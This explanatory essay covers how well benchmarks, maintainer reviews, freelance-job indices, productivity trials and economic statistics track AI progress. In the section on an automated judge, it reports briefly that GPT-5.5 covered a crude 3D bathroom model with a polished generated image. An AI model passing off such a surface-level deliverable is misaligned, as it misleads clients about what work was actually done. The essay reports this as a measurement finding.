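For its March 2026 merge study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

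METR put each change into a private copy of the project as it had stood at the time. Maintainers reviewed the change much as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written it, then accepted it or requested revisions. METR counted changes that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. This shortcut was reasonable, because when maintainers looked at a few such failures, covering 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work.

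Maintainers also differ in taste, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

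The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code to not fixing the reported problem, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests but didn't work. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, although many of its failures were working but badly written code rather than code that failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

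The review was more lenient than usual in that METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real project would usually ask for. But it was also harsher, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR warns that the results therefore don't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. If maintainers accepted half of the passing changes at first and an agent successfully revised half of the rest, acceptance would rise to three quarters, though the maintainers would have had to write comments on every change they first rejected.

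### Whether acceptance rose more slowly

Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point faster to 20 points slower. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This excluded only GPT-5, which wrote untidy code, so one model accounted for more than half of the apparent difference. The results also varied by project. In Sphinx and pytest, acceptance rose over 20 points a year more slowly than test scores, but in scikit-learn it rose 12 points a year faster.

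The comparison between test scores and acceptance also depends on the unit. METR's adjusted and unadjusted figures imply that test scores averaged about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while adjusted acceptance averaged about 33% and rose by about 18 points a year. Acceptance gained fewer points, but each measure's yearly gain was roughly half its average level, so acceptance kept up in relative terms.

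METR also converted the results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizons were 4 minutes and 2 minutes, which suggests that the horizon based on maintainers' judgments grew more slowly. But SWE-bench Verified has too few long tasks to measure this well. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from 158 months slower to 2 months faster, and METR draws no conclusion from it. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstated how much acceptable code these models wrote, but we can infer very little from it about how much the scores overstated the speed of improvement.

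### The Remote Labor Index

Open-source maintainers aren't paying clients, and small bug fixes are a narrow kind of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers much more of the freelance market. Its 240 projects are mostly jobs that professionals on the freelance platform Upwork had already done, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs, music and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's deliverable. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, but a few big jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

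Three human judges compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and grade it as worse, and not something a reasonable client would accept; as good, and acceptable; or better. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement would be high even by chance, because nearly everything the first models produced was unacceptable. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

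This comparison, unlike METR's, counts the professional's deliverable as a success by definition, so nobody knows how often a second professional would match the first. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. If freelance work varies similarly, even an excellent freelancer would score well below 100%.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

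The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work that reviewers can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that this tilts the collection towards multimedia, where models are generally weaker than with text. A low score therefore partly reflects how poorly models see, draw and animate.

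### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The top score has since risen very quickly.

| Date | Leading model | Automation rate | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Manus's own agent product |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Code with added tools, an AI critic and $150 a project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High reasoning effort |

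The July figure comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* has the first reported figure, 16.1%. The latest result is in a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. In May, Gary Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%. The July results were consistent with his guess but didn't include that model. By November, another Claude model had scored twice his upper limit.

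Part of the rise comes from changes in the test set-up. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first evaluations had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs, the other organisation behind the index, gives a maximum budget of $30 per project on its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the models had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. The default budget was $50, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more per token and the Center for AI Safety wanted most projects to finish before the money ran out.

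The new set-up also included a critic, a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client might and sent it back for revision. This partly addresses METR's complaint about single attempts, though the feedback comes from another model rather than the client.

The Center compared scores from the new set-up with earlier scores from the old ones, so it is unclear exactly how much the models themselves improved. In the original paper, GPT-5 scored 0.8% in one set-up and 1.7% in another, although that is a difference of only two projects. Even if the new set-up doubled every model's score, Fable 5's 15.8% would be equivalent to 7.9% in the old one, still three times the best score of October 2025. Better tools alone are therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

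The jump to 41.3% is harder to interpret. Anthropic leaves the details of its methods to a separate system card, and its table mixes effort levels, with Fable 5.2 at high effort and the other models at their highest available. The jump is unlikely to be due to chance. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals, but if the 240 projects were a random sample, the interval would be about 35% to 48% around 41.3% and about 11% to 21% around 15.8%. Fable 5.1's small gain over Fable 5 could therefore easily be noise.

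Whether progress sped up also depends on the unit. The best score rose by 13 points in about eight months and then by 25 points in about four, a large acceleration in points. But the first rise was 2.7 doublings and the second was 1.4, so the score doubled about every three months in both periods. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) dates the latest result to 9 November and cautions against projecting this doubling forward, because the score has a maximum. From 41.3%, it can double only slightly more than once.

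### Why an automated judge exaggerated the gain

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to avoid the cost of human judging. The judge opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined acceptance rate of 3.3%. The Center then tried the judge on two new models.

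| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge can only notice this by opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

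The Center considers the automated judge useful for tracking relative progress because it ranked the models nearly correctly, but it would have been badly misleading about speed. Human judges' scores rose 5 points from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, while the automated judge's scores rose about 16. The automated judge was accurate for old models and lenient towards new ones. If it had been equally lenient towards every model, it would have got the rate of growth right. The same problem could occur with any automated grader calibrated on weaker models.

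The Center also tried to apply METR's time-horizon method, since it knew how long each project had taken the professional. The method assumes that models fail more often on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate was flat or rose slightly with project length. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A model's horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs it can complete, or how long they can be.

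### GDPval, APEX-Agents and AA-Briefcase

Three other benchmarks also use professional tasks, but they produce very different scores.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 91 |
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Multi-week office projects |
| Grading | Experts compare it with a professional's work | An AI checks a list of facts | A list of criteria |
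| Early top score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3% with every criterion met (Claude Fable 5) |

The first two columns come from Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours, and APEX-Agents' take about two. Experts invented both sets, whereas most of the Remote Labor Index comes from jobs that clients had paid for. GDPval supplies exactly the files needed for each task. In APEX-Agents, those files are mixed in with irrelevant documents and half-finished projects, as they might be on an ordinary office computer. But its designers revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the tasks may not be typical of the job.

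On both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though with different reasoning settings, so no single figure can describe how much AI work a client would accept. The amount depends mostly on the client. A language model can make a spreadsheet for an account manager much more easily than an animated advertisement. Brand and Burnham expect that if models score high on these benchmarks, professionals will delegate more of their tasks and spend more time checking the results.

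GDPval was already closer to saturation than the other benchmarks in the review. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than the model's predecessor. As with other internal benchmarks, outsiders can't check what the points represent.

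AA-Briefcase spreads the information a model needs across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlook whole files or produce unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources. These mistakes make a client's acceptance harder to interpret, because a busy client might approve the work and discover the problem months later.

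The most direct test comes from Epoch AI, which gave models its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The models can do much of the work, but an employer who needs the whole job done would still have to finish or redo it.

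### When scores overstate speed and when they understate it

Let *P* be the share of tasks on which a model passes the test, and *q* the share of passing work that clients accept. The share of tasks that ends in accepted work is

$$A = P \times q$$

If *q*, the share of passing work that a client would accept, stays at one half while the score rises from 40% to 80%, accepted work rises from 20% to 40%. Both double, but the score gains 40 percentage points and accepted work gains 20. A constant *q* therefore misleads only people who measure speed in percentage points.

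A changing *q* is more serious, because no choice of unit can correct for it. If *q* falls from one half to one quarter over the same period, accepted work stays at 20%, and clients see no improvement despite the higher score. That could happen if developers train for the test and neglect everything else. If *q* rises from one half to three quarters, accepted work triples to 60% while the score doubles.

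METR's study has a small example of the second kind. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of changes that passed the tests only rose from 60 to 63. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code, and its horizon based on maintainers' judgments was 8 minutes, compared with 4 for Opus 4. The tests recorded almost none of that improvement because they don't check style.

A second source of error is that a benchmark may test single steps while a client wants the whole job. If a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *s*, and any failure ruins the job, then the chance of completing it is

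$$C = s^n$$

For a job with 20 independent steps, this gives:

| Success on each step | Completed jobs |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A rise from 95% to 99% looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps, and people might call that benchmark saturated. Yet completed jobs more than double, from about 36% to 82%. Lower down the scale, large gains on the benchmark can produce almost no finished work. A model that goes from 50% to 80% on each step has improved by 30 points, but it still completes only about one job in a hundred. For 20 steps the turning point is about 85%. Below it, an extra point on each step adds less than a point to completed jobs, and above it, more. (In percentage terms completed jobs always grow faster than step success, but a client will hardly notice a rise from one job in a million to one in a hundred.)

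The steps in a real job are rarely independent, and agents can repair mistakes. If a model with 95% success on each step catches and fixes half of its errors, its effective success rate rises to 97.5%, and it completes 60% of 20-step jobs instead of 36%. This may be why the critic helped on the Remote Labor Index. We also can't infer the number of steps from a job's length alone. If every hour of human work added another chance of failure, models would have done worse on the longer freelance projects, and they didn't.

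The general pattern still helps explain why partial-credit scores and the amount of finished work can rise at different rates. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 meets 66.1% of the criteria on a revised version of AA-Briefcase, up from 61.5% for Fable 5.1. On the Remote Labor Index, where a project either succeeds or fails, the share of acceptable projects more than doubled, from 17.9% to 41.3%. Stricter grading is only one possible reason for the difference, since the two benchmarks contain different jobs. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, which make up a good part of the Remote Labor Index and have little to do with searching through office files.

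## Whether people with AI finish more work

An AI system that can't finish a job alone may still help a person finish it sooner. Researchers measure this uplift in experiments, but each experiment covers only the models available at the time.

The first large experiments tested tools that suggest code as a programmer types. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes a trial in which GitHub Copilot sped up developers by about 56% on a simple web server, and three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. The web server was probably an easy task for the AI, since the model's training data likely included a lot of similar code. In the field experiments, the number of completed tasks can rise without any extra work being done if developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

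### Sixteen developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Their trial for METR, run between February and June 2025, involved 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects. The developers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in.

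The researchers measured the change in working time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A negative *S* means AI saved time. *S* was +19%, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so a two-hour task took about 23 minutes longer when the developer could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%.

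These developers were hard to help because they had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for other programmers or later models. The trial measured uplift at only one time, so it can't show how fast uplift is changing. Its more lasting finding may be that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 39 percentage points.

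### The tasks missing from the second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who brought over 800 tasks. By then many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
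| From August 2025, returning | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Some reports misread the minus signs and described the new results as slowdowns. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to other posts that announced an 18% productivity boost as if METR had established one. METR called its own data an unreliable signal, and both new intervals include zero.

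The first two rows do not give a reliable rate of progress, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second row, the tasks were different, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Task time with AI fell from 1.19 times the normal time to 0.82 times, or by 31%, in roughly half a year. Even if the two samples were independent and comparable, the published intervals would put that fall between about 5% and 50%.

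The bigger problem was that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours unaided. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and saves 10% on each of the other seven, which reduces the total from 20 hours to about 14, a saving of about 30%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%. Random assignment still gives a valid estimate for the remaining seven tasks, but those are the ones on which AI helps least.

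METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the published data and gives some idea of how large the bias could be. Across all the data, AI saved about 6% of task time. It saved 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. To produce a deliberately high estimate, TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favorable cases, which raised the saving to about 20%. That is still far below what many users report, but the calculation can't account for a missing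 task on which AI would have saved 90%.

The first trial had this kind of selection too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he kept important or daunting tasks out of that trial, along with large open-ended ones on which AI might have helped more. So the 19% slowdown may be too pessimistic as well. If the selection became stronger between the trials, as METR believes, the measured improvement is smaller than the real one.

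### What people say they gain

In its next study, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it because it isn't worth that much.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. On one of those questions, respondents estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

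This gives a rough rate, but it relies on one survey and people's memories. The March 2025 estimate of 1.3 also refers to the months of METR's first trial, when experienced developers thought AI made them faster but were actually slower. The survey and the trial involved different people and questions, so their disagreement doesn't prove the survey wrong. If people exaggerated by the same proportion at both dates, the ratio between the two estimates would still be correct. Nobody has shown that they did, and enthusiasm for AI may have grown in the meantime for reasons other than its usefulness.

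METR gives several reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

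In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) tried to measure time savings from records rather than memory. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR compared that with the time the staff had spent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift, partly because the language model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and partly because the transcripts leave out everything the staff did without Claude Code.

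METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four in meetings, and who codes four times as fast with AI. This person does the equivalent of 20 hours' work in a day, a gain of 2.5 times. But that assumes there is enough useful coding to fill 16 hours at the old speed. If the job needs only four hours of coding at that speed, the person finishes it in one, and the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.6 times. For most people, the gain is probably between the two. In one staff member's sample, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

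The transcripts also suggest that METR's trials could underestimate how much AI speeds up work. The person with the largest time saving ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the trials timed tasks one by one.

### How much code AI writes

Companies more often publish the share of their code that AI writes. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% of new code in 2026, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. Anthropic puts its share at over 80%, but also reported finding no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

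Those two statements from Anthropic can both be true. If writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's week and AI does 80% of the writing instantly, that saves 24% of the week, so the researcher can do about 1.3 times as much work. Even if AI wrote all the code, the gain would be only about 1.4 times. The researcher spends the rest of the week choosing experiments, waiting for results and checking them, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how quickly those tasks get done. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but that rate depends on computing power as well as on how quickly the staff work.

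The share that outsiders can count is much lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, and found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. This doesn't refute the companies' figures, because the organisations are different and developers often submit AI-written code under their own names with no trace of the AI. Both counts also depend on how widely developers have adopted AI.

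### One company's attempt to double its output

A company's pull requests are a more direct measure of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double productivity within a year, which the company measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

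The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of that increase. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for general trends using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Its preferred estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. According to the study, these methods mistake gains from growing AI use for general changes over time.

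Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, then kept rising as they used it more. In the preferred model, each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written code goes with only about 1.7% more pull requests, but the total increase becomes large because that code can double many times in a few months.

Developers don't seem to have raised their pull request counts by splitting their work into smaller pieces, although they had an obvious reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine changes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about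 39% to 21%.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring. But undone changes are only the most obvious failures. Maintainers in METR's merge study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed their tests. Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers at other firms are less reassuring. According to *Vibe Coding*, individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

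He and his colleagues consider this company close to a best case, because it placed no limits on spending and encouraged staff to use AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% figure could be due to chance.

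### From code to released software

A pull request is a proposed code change, not a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and measured several stages of production. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because non-adopters from the same year might have been using AI undetected.

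Commits, which are small saved changes to code, rose by 180% once developers had autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. These figures average each developer's percentage change, so people who previously wrote little code strongly affect them. Agents that work alongside the developer increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who write most of the code.

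Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. More code is of limited use if nobody has time to review it, test it and prepare it for release. Using their estimates, and assuming that human effort stays the same, an increase by a factor *g* at one stage leads to this increase at the next:

$$g_{\text{next}} = \left(\frac{0.75}{g^3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

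The table applies the formula to autocomplete, starting from the measured increase in lines of code. The final column gives the measured gains for agents that work alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (start) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
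| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's two parameters to match the autocomplete figures, so the good fit there isn't independent evidence. The formula implies that even an unlimited amount of code from autocomplete would raise releases by less than 10%, because people would still have to do everything else. Agents have already raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help with later stages, for instance by preparing whole pull requests. As agents take over more of these stages, releases could start to grow faster even if code-writing hardly improves.

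Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps did not receive more ratings in total during their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. Either way, measuring progress by commits would show a boom that measuring it by use of new apps would not.

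This study wasn't randomised, and developers tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. That is far below the effect of agents on commits, but smaller gains could partly reflect who adopts a tool and when. Their data also covers only public code, which leaves out most software that companies write for themselves.

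### Novices in a biology laboratory

Outside software, AI can give good answers that a person cannot put into practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without language models, and registered the plan for the trial in advance. The participants attempted five tasks modelled on the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, which safety researchers worry AI could teach to people with bad intentions.

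About four people (5.2%) completed the workflow with AI, compared with about five (6.6%) without it. Models from mid-2025 clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists, even though models of that period did well on written biology tests. But so few people succeeded in either group that the comparison is imprecise. A rough confidence interval for the chance of success with AI runs from about a fifth of the chance without it to nearly three times that chance. A government that wants to know whether AI makes success somewhat more likely would need a much larger trial or easier tasks.

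The trial also took place at a single point in time. Researchers could attribute a higher success rate in a later trial to newer models only if the tasks, the training and the novices' prior experience with AI were about the same. Prior experience would be hard to hold constant, since people who have used chatbots for another year are probably better at asking them questions.

### Comparing one model generation with the next

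The best evidence on how AI's effect on developers' output is changing comes from Demirer and colleagues, because they used the same method to study tools from different years. Autocomplete in 2022 raised releases by 10%, and agents in 2025 raised them by a further 20%. The effect on commits roughly tripled, from 36% to 109%. The people who adopted autocomplete had been about three times as active as those who adopted agents, and active developers generally gain less, which could have exaggerated the growth. But the most active quarters of the two groups were similarly active, and among them the effect on commits also roughly tripled, from 21% to 62%.

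Those figures compare different kinds of tool. For successive models in the same tool, the two large studies reached different results. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits fell and then levelled off during the months of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues attributed the increase more to better models than to practice. In the other study, He and colleagues looked for similar jumps at their company and couldn't separate the effect of new models from that of growing use. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, they found a jump as large as those for the real releases.

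Demirer and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because a fall followed by a rise is harder to explain by steady learning. Their evidence still isn't conclusive, because Claude Code itself changed over those months. The comparison group also came from a year earlier, so anything else that increased activity on GitHub in late 2025 would look like an effect of the model.

A randomised trial could settle whether people finish more work with AI, but trials are getting harder to run. As AI improves, working without it becomes a bigger disadvantage, so researchers have to pay people more to do so. Models also change during a trial. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials with fixed tasks rather than ones participants choose. Fixed tasks would be easier to repeat with each new model, but they would be less like people's own work. The main strength of METR's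 first trial was that participants did their own work.

Researchers could also compare people using a new model with people using an old one, instead of with people using no AI. Fewer developers would refuse to take part, and the study would directly measure how much more people get done after a year of AI progress. The AI company would need to keep the old model available, and researchers would have to decide whether to run it in its original harness or the current one. They would also need enough participants to detect a modest difference. METR's estimate for its 47 new developers had a confidence interval 24 percentage points wide, which could hide a substantial improvement from one model to the next.

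## Whether business and economic figures measure AI or its adoption

Governments and companies already publish figures on productivity, profits, jobs and sales. These cover far more people than uplift trials, which are small, slow and increasingly hard to staff. The usual objection to judging AI by these figures is that they depend as much on how society uses AI as on AI itself. A model can improve greatly in a year when few firms buy it, and firms can produce much more with an unchanged model once they have learned to use it.

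### Splitting an outcome into parts

The objection can be written as an equation:

$$O = C \times A \times K$$

*O* is the total outcome. *C* is capability, meaning what AI contributes per user under fixed working arrangements. *A* is adoption, and *K* is complementary change, which covers training, reorganisation, regulation and anything else that affects how much users get out of the same model. Because the factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add:

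$$g_O = g_C + g_A + g_K, \qquad g = \ln\frac{\text{new value}}{\text{old value}}$$

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share was about 22% by July 2026. The growth rate of adoption was therefore ln(22/18), or 0.20, which would raise the outcome by 22% even if no model had improved. If the outcome had actually risen by 50%, its growth rate would be 0.41. Subtracting adoption leaves 0.21, or about 23%, for capability and complementary change together. Researchers would need a separate measure of either capability or complementary change to divide that remainder between them.

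Even adoption is hard to measure. The 18% of firms that the Census Bureau counts as using AI employ 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025.

Measured adoption also depends on the wording of the survey question. Fortune (2024) reported that the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. On the same question, adoption was around 9% in mid-2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. A chart that joined the two series would show adoption doubling in half a year, partly because the new question was broader.

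The equation also makes the factors look more independent than they are. Many firms buy AI because it has become good enough for their work, so some of the growth in adoption is a delayed effect of better models. Subtracting all of that growth would understate the contribution of capability.

### The J-curve and the electric motor

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how complementary change can make measured productivity fall for a while even as a firm improves. Suppose a firm of 100 people sells 100 units a year. It buys AI, and ten of its people spend a year retraining colleagues and redesigning the work. Sales drop to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people have made the firm better organised, which is valuable, but statisticians have no good way to count that as output.

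Two years later, everyone is back at ordinary work and the firm sells 115 units. Measured productivity has risen 28% from its low point. This exaggerates the improvement, because the firm is now benefiting from an investment that the statistics never recorded. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, in a rough J shape. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected American figures for similar investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, and their estimate of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

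In the equation, the dip is a fall in *K*. If reorganising temporarily cut the value of each use by 18%, it would cancel the 22% rise in adoption, and the outcome would stay flat.

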